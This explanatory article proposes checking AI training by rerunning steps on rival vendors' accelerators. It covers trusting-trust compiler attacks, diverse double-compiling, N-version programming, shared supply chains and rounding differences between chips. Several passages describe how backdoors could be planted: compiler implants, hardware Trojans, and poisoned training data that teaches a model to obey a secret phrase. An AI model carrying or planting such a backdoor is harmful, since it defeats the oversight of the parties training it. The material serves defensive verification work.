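# Cross-checking AI training on accelerators from rival vendors and states

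## What is a trusting-trust attack, and how does diverse double-compiling expose one?

Cross-vendor checking is a proposed safeguard for AI training in which one party repeats part of a training run on chips from a different manufacturer and compares the results. It suits projects in which several companies or states train one model together without trusting each other's hardware and software. The trainer is the party whose chips carry out the main run, and the verifier is the party that repeats the work on chips it trusts more. The method builds on diverse double-compiling (DDC), a computer security test for sabotaged compilers, which are the programs that translate human-readable source code into instructions a processor can execute.

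Suppose four governments train a model in one shared data centre. Each sends engineers to read the training code, and all four delegations approve it. But one government can tamper with a layer beneath that code, perhaps because its intelligence service has an agent at the firm that supplies the compiler, or because its own industry makes the chips. The machines could then compute something slightly different from what the code specifies, and the other three delegations could read the code for years without finding out.

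### From training code to silicon

The AI models considered here are very large collections of numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time. In each training step, the program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones. It then computes the gradients, which show the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and changes the weights accordingly. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, so developers run it on accelerators, chips built for that arithmetic, such as NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend.

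Repeating a training step exactly requires the full training state, which is everything the step depends on. This includes the weights, the program's position in the data, and the internal state of its random-number generator. It also includes the running averages from earlier steps that are usually kept by the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash, but somebody else can also use a checkpoint to repeat the steps that followed it.

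The parties can compare two checkpoints by exchanging hashes. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If the hashes match, the files are, for practical purposes, identical. If they don't match, the hashes don't show how much the files differ. This is a problem for AI training because chips from different makers round their sums differently even when nobody has tampered with them.

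The delegations read the training code, but not the layers between that code and the numbers it produces. The training code calls libraries of numerical routines. A compiler turns those routines into machine code for one type of accelerator, and a driver sends the machine code to the device. Firmware, which is software stored on the device, manages the chip's operation, and the lowest layer is the chip's circuits. Whoever controls one of these layers can change the results of everything above it.

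### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic demonstration of a trusting-trust attack in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983 (Cox 2023, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*). The lecture was printed as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson 1984). His target was the Unix C compiler, which is itself written in C. To produce a new version of such a compiler, programmers compile its source with the binary (the executable machine code) of the old version.

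Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this arrangement. C programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The maintainer of a compiler that does not yet support `\v` wants to add a source line that defines it in terms of itself, but the existing binary rejects that line. He therefore writes 11 there first, compiles the source, and installs the result. The new binary supports `\v`, so he can now replace the 11 with the self-referring definition. The number no longer appears in the source, but each binary still compiles it into the next. A compiler's behaviour can thus depend on something that appeared only in the source of an earlier version.

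The attack uses the same mechanism:

1. Thompson added a routine to the compiler's source that recognised the source of the Unix login command and deliberately miscompiled it. The resulting login program accepted each user's real password and also one that Thompson knew.
2. He added a second routine that recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both routines into the output. For this he needed a self-reproducing program, one that prints its own source and can carry any amount of extra text along with it.
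3. He compiled the altered source with the ordinary compiler and installed the binary as the official one.
4. He deleted both routines from the source.

Anyone who then recompiled the compiler's clean source with the installed binary got another tampered binary, which would put the back door into every login program it compiled. Reading the source of the login command or the compiler would not reveal the tampering. Security researchers call this a trusting-trust attack, after the lecture's title.

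Paul Karger and Roger Schell described a self-maintaining trap door of this sort in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Thompson, who later built one, credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that he used it successfully against another group at Bell Labs, and that he also tampered with the disassembler, which a suspicious programmer would have used to inspect the binary. Because of a bug, the compiler grew by one byte at each recompilation. The group noticed this and experimented with the compiler until the self-reproduction broke, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which corrects the dissertation's claim that the victims never detected the attack.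 Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found.

Attacks on programmers' tools have also happened outside the laboratory. Wheeler cites XcodeGhost, a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software. The security firm FireEye estimated in 2015 that XcodeGhost had put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. It did not need to reproduce itself to do this. For self-reproducing attacks, Wheeler cites one programmer's recollection of a poisoned university compiler that survived recompilation from source, which is thin evidence of how common such attacks are. He argues for taking them seriously because of how much an attacker could gain. In his dissertation, he points out that a government could assign hundreds of experts to the task for decades, and few compiler suppliers could withstand that.

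### Why recompiling is not enough

A natural response is to rebuild the compiler from its source and see whether the same binary comes out. This works for projects with reproducible builds, where anyone using the same source, tools and settings gets the same bits. If an intruder inserts malicious code into a product on the supplier's build server, an outsider who repeats the build will get a file that differs from the supplier's. Wheeler recommends reproducible builds against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, whose build process intruders had subverted, and he notes that the Tails operating system already lets users rebuild and verify its image.

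Repeating the build does not expose Thompson's attack, because everyone who repeats it uses the same tampered compiler and gets the same tampered result. Compiler developers' standard self-test also misses the attack. The new compiler compiles itself, and the developers check that the output no longer changes from one generation to the next. A tampered compiler that copies itself faithfully will pass this test.

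Two compilers almost never produce the same machine code from the same source, so if the tester compiles the source with a second compiler and compares the two binaries, they will differ even when neither has been tampered with. The tester would then have to prove that two different programs always behave alike, which no general procedure can do. The tester therefore needs a way to use a second compiler and still end up with two files that should be identical.

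### The double compilation

The programmer Henry Spencer sketched the idea behind diverse double-compiling in a 1998 mailing-list post. David A. Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, named the method and first demonstrated it publicly in Wheeler (2010), *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper he had presented at a security conference in December 2005. His 2009 dissertation added formal proofs and larger tests.

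Let s be the published source of the suspect compiler, let T be an independent compiler for the same language, and let c(s, X) be the binary produced when compiler X compiles s. In diverse double-compiling, the tester first compiles s with T to get an intermediate compiler, B1 = c(s, T), and then compiles s with B1 to get B2 = c(s, B1). Finally, the tester compares B2, bit for bit, with the binary that the supplier distributed.

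A compiler that produces code for Intel-type processors illustrates why this works. In the clean case, the supplier honestly compiles the source code s with an earlier build of the same compiler and distributes binary A. In the sabotaged case, the supplier publishes the same clean source but distributes binary M, which contains Thompson's two routines. The tester's compiler T may run on, and produce code for, a different processor family, such as the Motorola 68000 in Wheeler's example.

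| Operation | Clean case | Sabotaged case |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier distributes | A | M |
| Distributed binary compiles s | A again: passes | M again: passes |
| T compiles s | B1 | B1 |
| B1 compiles s | B2, identical to A | B2, identical to A |
| Tester compares B2 with the distributed binary | Same bits | Different bits |

B1 and A contain very different machine code, because B1 consists of Motorola instructions and a different compiler produced it. But both are translations of s, so each compiles C source into Intel code by the rules in s. They must therefore produce identical binaries when given the same input, which here is s. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will translate it into different machine code, but both translations will print 4.

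The sabotaged binary M is not used to produce B1 or B2, so its malicious routines never run and cannot copy themselves into either. B2 is therefore clean, and its mismatch with M exposes the tampering. The second row of the table is a preliminary check that Wheeler recommends as a control. If the distributed binary cannot reproduce itself, the tester does not yet have the right source, settings or environment, and a later mismatch would be uninformative.

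The 2005 paper covered only compilers that compile themselves. Many suppliers build a release with an older version or with another compiler, and Wheeler calls either one the parent. To handle this, the dissertation has T compile the parent's source, and the resulting compiler then compiles the suspect's source.

### What the test assumes

Wheeler proved three theorems about the procedure, using an automated prover and a separate program to check its output. The central theorem is that if B2 and the suspect binary are identical, and the assumptions hold, then the suspect binary corresponds exactly to its source. The second is that the two binaries will always be identical if nobody has tampered with anything and the conditions are right. (The third derives one premise of the second from facts about the compiler that built the parent.) A mismatch therefore shows only that some assumption has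 failed, and the cause could be sabotage or a forgotten compiler setting.

The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Processor timing may vary, and the compiler's threads may finish in an unpredictable order, as long as neither affects the output. Timestamps embedded in files are a common cause of differing output. T need not be deterministic, because the tester compares only the output of B1, not B1 itself. However, T must interpret every construct in the source the same way the supplier's compiler does.

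The tester also needs the complete source and build instructions that the supplier claims to have used to make the binary. DDC tests whether the binary came from that source, but not whether the source is benign. If s itself contains a back door, the back door will appear in A, B1 and B2, and the comparison will still succeed. Wheeler mentions that a 2015 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly added usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, which DDC would typically not have caught. People still have to read the source after a successful test, but they now know that it corresponds to the program that runs.

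The security depends mostly on the assumption that T does not carry the same implant. Wheeler calls T "trusted" only in the sense that the tester has good reason to think nothing in it will corrupt this compilation in the way the suspect has been corrupted. T may contain bugs, and even a back door aimed at some other program. It has to compile only one program, once, so it can be very slow and lack most of the features users expect. Such a simple compiler is also easier to verify.

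An old compiler can make a good T, because one written long before the suspect compiler existed is unlikely to contain a routine that recognises it. This holds only if the old copy is authentic, so Wheeler advises testers to prefer protected original media to a download, which an attacker could have altered recently. An old version of the suspect compiler itself makes a poor T, since both versions may derive from the same tampered compiler.

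Replacing the suspect compiler with T would move all the trust to T, so an attacker would again need to subvert only one program. T would probably also be slow. With DDC, the attacker has to subvert both the suspect compiler and T, and both implants have to produce exactly the same bits. The tester can also choose T after the attacker has acted, repeat the test with several independent compilers, or write a compiler and keep it private. Wheeler compares the resulting assurance to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because the theorems are certain only if their assumptions hold, and the tester's confidence in T always rests on evidence about who made it and how.

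### What Wheeler's tests found

The dissertation includes one test on a compiler known to be malicious. Wheeler adapted a pair of small Lisp compilers, one correct and one with a trusting-trust attack, that the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written, so that they used a common dialect of Lisp. Both compiled a factorial function into the same machine code, and both could reproduce themselves from the correct compiler's source. The malicious one produced altered code when it compiled a toy login program. DDC, with an existing Lisp implementation as T, produced a binary identical to the correct compiler and different from the malicious one. A listing of the differences immediately showed code that looked for the login program. The example is tiny, and Wheeler knew the answer beforehand, but DDC did catch the kind of attack it was designed for.

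His earlier test, on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), is more instructive about honest failures. Wheeler used the widespread GNU compiler, GCC, as T. He expected a match and at first did not get one. After much searching he found two causes, neither of them malicious:

- tcc mishandled a conversion between number formats. As a result, a copy of tcc that tcc had compiled chose a longer encoding for certain instructions than a copy that GCC had compiled. The instructions had the same effect, but their bytes differed.
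- tcc stored a certain type of number in 12 bytes although it used only 10, and it never set the other two. Their content depended on whatever happened to be in memory. For the number zero, one copy of tcc wrote twelve zero bytes and the other wrote eleven followed by a stray value.

Once he had patched both faults, the hashes of the compiler and its support library matched. The match is weak evidence that the compiler was free of implants, because GCC had also produced the first tcc binary in the chain under test, so an implant that originated in GCC could have reached both sides of the comparison. The experiment showed that bit-for-bit agreement was attainable, and it uncovered a real compiler defect.

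Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method worked on a large compiler. He first wanted to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but the project had not recorded enough information to rebuild it exactly. He therefore built his own binary of GCC version 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler, icc, as T, because it came from a different company and had a separate code base. Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC. As before, the first comparison failed. The finished binary included the name of the build directory, so both builds had to use the same one. The build scripts also reused a library from the first stage in the second, contrary to GCC's documentation, so the final program mixed output from two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the scripts, the results were identical bit for bit. The check covered GCC's C compiler but not the assembler,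 the linker or the operating system.

Wheeler describes only one later application of diverse double-compiling to a working compiler in any detail. It involves GNU Mes, a small C compiler from which programmers can rebuild an entire operating system. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc as well, and got the same bits each time. Wheeler welcomes this but counts it as limited support, since the three distributions share many components and the first three tests all relied on GCC. The same implant could therefore have been present in all of those three tests and still produced matching results.

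An attacker who cannot subvert T might try to interfere with the test itself. A tampered operating system could show the tester a clean copy of the compiler and run a different one, so Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its disk. An attacker could also put the malicious code into the source of a single release and remove it from the next, by which time the binary already carries it. To guard against this, testers should run DDC on every release. They can also widen the test by treating the operating system, the libraries and the start-up software as parts of the "compiler" and rebuilding them all from source on an independent machine. Firmware can be included too, if the tester can get its source. Wheeler thinks DDC could extend to chips, but this is harder because it would require a test of whether two circuits are equal, and no such test is as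 simple as comparing two files.

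## What would agreement between two vendors' chips prove?

Testers can compare what two circuits compute instead of comparing the circuits themselves. If two vendors' accelerators run the same training step and arrive at the same training state, either both ran it correctly or both made exactly the same error. A match is therefore stronger evidence that both ran the step correctly when a shared error is less likely, and that depends on what the two machines have in common.

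### From compilers to training steps

Each part of diverse double-compiling has a counterpart in training:

| Diverse double-compiling | Cross-vendor check |
|---|---|
| Published source of the compiler | Training code, settings, data and starting checkpoint |
| Suspect compiler | Trainer's accelerator stack: compiler, numerical libraries, driver, firmware and chip |
| Independent compiler T | Verifier's accelerator stack, from another vendor |
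| Binary that the supplier distributed | Training state that the trainer reports after the step |
| Binary that the tester builds | Training state that the verifier computes |

The analogy fails in two places. First, training has no counterpart to DDC's second compilation, the stage that makes the files comparable bit for bit. A training step produces numbers, which do not translate the training code the way a newly built compiler would. The verifier therefore has to compare the two vendors' results directly, and any difference in how their chips round will show up. In this respect the check is closer to N-version programming, an older method in which several teams write a program from the same specification, run their versions side by side, and accept the majority's output.

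The other difference is that comparing chips' results can miss an implant that acts only on some inputs. An implant in a compiler binary is part of the file even while inactive, so comparing files exposes it, but an implant in a chip or its firmware that stays dormant during a training step leaves the result unchanged. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of back doors hidden in the structure of neural networks, warns that hardware Trojans (malicious circuits in a chip) can activate dormant gates at run time, and that a malicious compiler can put back parts of a model that inspectors had removed.

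A successful DDC test thus covers everything the compiler will later compile, whereas a successful cross-vendor check covers only the step that the verifier repeated. The narrower check is still useful because the parties care more about the model than about the chip, and the step's result is correct if the implant stayed dormant. But they learn nothing about the steps they did not repeat.

### One check from start to finish

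Suppose a trainer uses NVIDIA GPUs and a verifier uses Huawei Ascend chips. Suppose also that both use numerical routines such as the RepOps library, which fixes the order of every sum, so that honest machines agree to the last bit. They could check step 5,001 as follows:

1. Before training, the parties agree on the code, data and settings, and each party records their hashes.
2. The trainer saves a checkpoint after step 5,000, runs step 5,001, and publishes the hashes of the training states before and after it.
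3. The verifier obtains the checkpoint, the code and the batch of data for the step, and confirms that their hashes match the records.
4. The verifier compiles the code with the Ascend compiler and runs the step.
5. The verifier hashes the new training state and compares the result with the hash that the trainer published.

The trainer has to publish its hash before it sees the verifier's result. Otherwise it could simply copy the verifier's hash.

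A match shows that the state after step 5,001 follows from the state after step 5,000. If someone altered the weights at step 3,000, the step 5,000 checkpoint contains the alteration and both machines carry it forward. The verifier therefore needs a chain of hashes that leads back to a starting point it trusts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of verified training for customers who pay a provider to adapt a model. The customer starts from weights whose hash it knows and trusts, and checks that the provider's final checkpoint results from running every step with the declared settings and data.

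### Mismatches and majorities

A mismatch has many possible causes. Either machine could contain an implant or have suffered a hardware fault, one party could have installed a different version of a library, or the data could have arrived in a different order. Wheeler's first comparisons for both tcc and GCC failed for innocent reasons, and an AI software stack has more settings to get wrong than a single compiler. A hostile verifier could also cause mismatches to delay the run.

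With only two systems, the parties can detect a disagreement but cannot tell from it which machine is wrong. Safety systems built from two programs generally stop when the programs disagree. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnect if the outputs of their two processors differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, and a Swedish railway system with two programs turns the signals red. Training can also stop safely, because the trainer can return to a checkpoint. The parties can then compare intermediate values to find the first operation on which the machines disagreed, and recompute only that operation on a third machine. This machine can be very slow, like Wheeler's compiler T.

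A third accelerator makes voting possible. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes a flight control system with three flight computers, each containing three computing lanes. If one lane produces an erroneous output, the other two mark it as failed. The computers also read three radio altimeters and use the middle value, so a single faulty altimeter cannot distort the value they use. If one altimeter has already failed and the remaining two disagree by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both readings.

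If two vendors' chips agree and a third differs, the parties have good reason to examine the third chip first. This doesn't prove that the third chip is at fault, because the other two may share a faulty component. Agreement is also harder to trust when the chips' suppliers have a stake in the outcome. In a joint project, each chip may come from a different government's industry, and two governments could arrange for their chips to agree against the third.

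### Faithful execution of a bad plan

A cross-vendor check, like DDC, cannot detect malicious content in the inputs that both runs share. If someone has added documents to the training data that teach the model to obey a secret phrase, both vendors' chips will compute the same gradients from those documents, and the hashes will match. The hashes will also match if the training code contains a malicious line that all the delegations overlooked.

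*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates two goals. One is to verify that a model was "generated as claimed", and the other is to verify that the declared models, data and code have the required properties. A cross-vendor check directly serves only the first goal, but it indirectly helps with the second, because inspecting the declared data is pointless if the machines might have trained on something else. The paper also lists as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a verifier who re-runs part of a program.

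*Trusting What You Cannot See* says that its customer verifies, among other things, that the training data was not poisoned. This check would catch poison the provider added after the customer finalized the dataset, but not poison that was already in it.

A check certifies only the training steps it covers. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a related design in which a protected area of an ordinary processor recomputes randomly chosen training steps from an untrusted GPU. The final certificate covers only the audited steps, certifying that they were consistent with the declared procedure and that numerical differences stayed within set limits.

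Within those limits, repeating steps gives the parties evidence they can't easily get in other ways. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes another method of auditing outsourced training, notes that tests of a finished model's behaviour don't show that the provider followed the declared process, and that replaying the training gives more direct evidence. Chips can also attest to the software they run by signing a report with a built-in key, but *OVIG* describes this as an incomplete basis for trust, since it depends on the hardware's isolation and on protection against leaks. It also does little to reassure a government that distrusts the chip's maker, because the maker designed the part that signs the report.

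### Do separate versions fail separately?

If two systems fail independently, and each gives a wrong result once in a thousand tries, both will be wrong on the same try only once in a million. The case for N-version programming rested on this calculation. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that failures are independent.

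Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for a small anti-missile program. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, under instructions not to discuss the project, and wrote 27 versions in Pascal. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the output with that of a reference program. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from the reference.

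Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to work out how often versions would fail together by chance. If version i fails on a given input with probability pᵢ, then under independence:

- the probability that no version fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇);
- the probability that exactly one version fails is P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)];
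- the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the versions failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, an excess of about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

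All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so using separate institutions did not prevent shared faults. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot one of the two angles that indicate a straight line, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged.

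Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that calculations assuming independent failures overstate the method's reliability, not that the method fails. They also cautioned that the result came from one small program and might not extend to others.

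A recent replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), used AI coding agents as the programmers. It gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different suppliers and in different languages often made the same errors. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both had failed at least once, and in 87 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs drew the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

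Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and counted an input as a failure if at least two members got it wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, whose 10,469 failures made up more than half of the total for all 48 programs. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, where two programs with the same fault outvoted the third. Voting thus protects much better against one bad system than against a fault that two systems share.

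These experiments probably overstate the danger that an honest error in one vendor's chip will escape a cross-vendor check. A joint failure in the experiments meant that two programs were wrong on the same input, even if in different ways. An error escapes an exact comparison only if both accelerators produce the same wrong bits throughout a training state of billions of numbers. Unrelated hardware faults would almost never produce such a match, but shared software could every time.

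Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault or implant that affects both systems, so that they agree on a wrong result. Failure rates are of little use for judging this risk when the cause is sabotage, because an attacker does not insert implants at random and will look for a component that both machines share. Testing cannot settle the matter either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiment. The parties have to examine how each system came about and look for common causes directly.

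### Precedents in aircraft and untrusted chips

Aircraft designers have combined different processors for decades. Identical spare computers protect against wear, because parts generally wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically extend to design faults, which every copy may contain.

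According to *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), the Airbus A320 has two sets of flight control computers from different manufacturers, one using Motorola 68010 processors and the other Intel 80186 processors. Each computer channel has one lane that issues commands and another that monitors them. For the later A330 and A340, Airbus had the software for the two lanes written in different programming languages.

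The Boeing 777 may offer a closer parallel to cross-vendor training. In a newsgroup post from a Lockheed address, Garlington (1996) wrote from memory that Boeing compiled the same source code with three different compilers for three different processors. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems also describes the processors as dissimilar, while Bartley, who worked at Boeing, calls the computing lanes identical. Garlington added that in his experience code diversity didn't mean much, and cited Knight and Leveson.

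Aircraft designers guard mainly against honest mistakes, but researchers who study hardware Trojans have applied the same idea to sabotage. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) describes a technique called SAFER PATH, which runs one program on several commercial processors from different vendors so that a Trojan in one of them cannot corrupt the final result. SAFER PATH requires hardware changes. The paper itself proposes a cheaper method for a single processor, which runs differently written variants of a program and, only in rare cases, a third variant that is very different. This could help a verifier who cannot obtain a rival's chip, but it relies on the Trojan reacting to one variant and not the other. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) also seeks high assurance from untrusted components, in cryptographic hardware.

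### What the vendors have in common

Accelerators from competing companies are less separate than their brands suggest. The table compares data-centre chips on the market in 2025. The foundry is the company that manufactures the chip for its designer, and high-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and holds the weights during training.

| | NVIDIA GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU | Huawei Ascend |
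|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | SMIC, and TSMC for some dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Micron, Samsung | Samsung, Micron | SK hynix, Samsung | Samsung and SK hynix in examined chips |
| Design tools | Mainly Synopsys and Cadence | Mainly Synopsys and Cadence | Mainly Synopsys and Cadence | Not publicly established |
| Compiler code | CUDA compiler, derived from LLVM | ROCm compiler, derived from LLVM | XLA, which uses LLVM's MLIR component | BiSheng, derived from LLVM |
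| Main frameworks | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch | MindSpore, PyTorch through an adapter |

The hardware rows are based partly on press reports and teardowns, and suppliers change between chip generations. The software rows are easier to confirm because the companies document their compilers and publish much of the code.

NVIDIA and AMD differ in chip design, instructions, firmware and drivers, but they share a foundry and some memory suppliers, and much of their software has common origins. Huawei's Ascend is the most separate of the four, though not completely. In 2025 the teardown firm TechInsights reported that samples of the Ascend 910C contained dies from TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and older memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei has since announced its own memory for later chips. In 2023 it said that it had worked with Chinese partners to develop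 design tools for chips of 14 nanometres and above. Ascend chips have finer circuits than that, and it is unclear how far these depend on American tools.

A shared supplier gives an attacker access to both machines, but the attacker would still have to make their errors match. A saboteur at TSMC, for example, would have to alter the very different circuits of an NVIDIA chip and an AMD chip so that both produced exactly the same wrong number at the same moment. Sabotaging the memory would be similarly awkward, because the two chips arrange their data differently.

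Shared software is more dangerous. PyTorch and JAX, the frameworks in which developers write training code, define each mathematical operation before any vendor's compiler translates it. If both parties install the same tampered copy of PyTorch, both machines will execute the same wrong operation. An implant in the common parts of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler components, could also alter a calculation before the code for the two chips diverges. The parties can reduce these risks by building the framework from source code that all of them have read and by running DDC on the compilers, but not by choosing a chip from another foundry.

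### The checking library as a common component

Efforts to make the chips agree can introduce a new common cause of error. If both sides install the same library to make the chips do arithmetic in the same order, an implant in that library's source will produce the same wrong result on both machines. A tampered data loader would have the same effect, and a tampered hash-comparison program could report a match every time.

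Knight and Leveson met a harmless form of the problem. In an earlier trial of the anti-missile program, versions had appeared to fail only because they did equivalent calculations in a different order and rounded differently. The researchers therefore gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers at limited precision. Four of the 27 used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision, so their programs got borderline cases wrong.

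The same function caused trouble for Ron and colleagues. The specification allowed two ways of checking an angle, again equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the function's tolerance made them give different answers in borderline cases. The programs from one of Google's Gemini models used a different method from the one in the reference program and failed the tests with those cases. An outright bug in the function would have affected every version that used it.

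Two parties who want identical bits need a common specification of the arithmetic, but not common code. Each can write its own routines to the specification, compile them with its own tools, and compare hashes with its own program. All the delegations can read the specification, which is much shorter than a numerical library. Separate authors may still make the same mistakes in the difficult parts, as the students did, so the parties should test their routines against each other on awkward inputs, such as very large and very small numbers, before the training run.

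## Why do different accelerators give different results for the same training step?

Accelerators from different makers usually give slightly different results for the same training step, mostly because of rounding. They store numbers in floating-point formats, which resemble scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. When the exact result of an operation needs more digits than the format has, the chip rounds it to a nearby number that fits.

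### Rounding and the order of addition

The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 24 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. Just above 1 the gap is 2⁻²³, or about 0.0000001, but near 100,000,000 it is 8. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 in FP32 has no effect, and so the order of a sum can change its result:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
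- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the bracket should come to −99,999,999, but the nearest FP32 number is −100,000,000. Both lines follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Each addition is accurate to within one part in 2²⁴ of its result, but when large terms cancel, the rounding error may be all that remains.

Training relies heavily on shorter number formats, which round more coarsely. FP16 has 11 significant binary digits and bfloat16 only 8, so the next bfloat16 number after 256 is 258.

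Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and an accelerator computes many parts of that sum at once. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the order of addition as the main reason two correct programs differ in their bits. A GPU runs many threads, small strands of computation, side by side. Each thread adds up its own values, then the threads in a group combine their subtotals, and then the groups combine theirs. NVIDIA's groups have 32 threads and those of AMD's data-centre GPUs have 64, so a program that adds group by group can follow a different order on each. Programs also cut the matrices into blocks, and the block size, which programmers normally choose for speed, changes the order too.

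Some programs let each thread add its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on timing, so the same chip may give different results on two runs. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran one PyTorch operation 10,000 times on identical inputs. The NVIDIA chip gave the same output every time, while the AMD chip gave three different outputs.

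### Rounding inside the matrix units

Most additions in training happen in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. These circuits multiply small blocks of numbers and add the products to a running total. A program supplies the blocks and receives the total, but it can't control the rounding in between, which the manufacturers don't document.

In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) worked out the rules for three generations of AMD chips by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. They then wrote software models of the circuits and tested them against the chips on random inputs. Their early model of the MI300 series disagreed with the hardware on one FP16 input in a million, and these mismatches led them to a rounding step they had overlooked. The final version matched on ten million inputs. The table combines their findings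 with earlier ones on NVIDIA chips.

| Matrix unit, with 16-bit inputs | Products added at once | Final rounding to FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | Cuts off extra digits |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | Cuts off extra digits |
| AMD MI100 | 4 in FP16, 2 in bfloat16 | To the nearest number |
| AMD MI250 | Adds in pairs and rounds each time | To the nearest number |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | To the nearest number |

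Suppose a total is exactly 1 + 2⁻²³ + 2⁻²⁴, which lies halfway between two FP32 numbers. The AMD chips round a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, here 1 + 2⁻²², while the NVIDIA chips drop the 2⁻²⁴ and return 1 + 2⁻²³. Dropping digits always moves a result towards zero, so the errors tend to build up instead of cancelling. Khattak and colleagues used their models to simulate a method for high-precision multiplication with 16-bit numbers. The B200's errors were consistently larger than those of the AMD chips and grew with the size of the matrices.

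The units also differ in how many digits they keep while adding. The sum 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ equals 1 + 2⁻²³, which FP32 can store exactly. NVIDIA's older V100 keeps only 23 binary places during the addition (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*), so it loses both small terms and returns 1. The H100 and the MI300X keep enough places to return the exact answer. On the MI250, the answer depends on the positions of the terms. The two small terms survive if they are paired with each other, but both are lost if one is paired with the 1.

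A chip that adds more products at once rounds less often. If a program sums 4,096 FP16 products by working straight through the list, an H100 rounds the running total 256 times, an MI300X 512 times and an MI100 1,024 times. Two chips can therefore give different results even if they receive the products in the same order.

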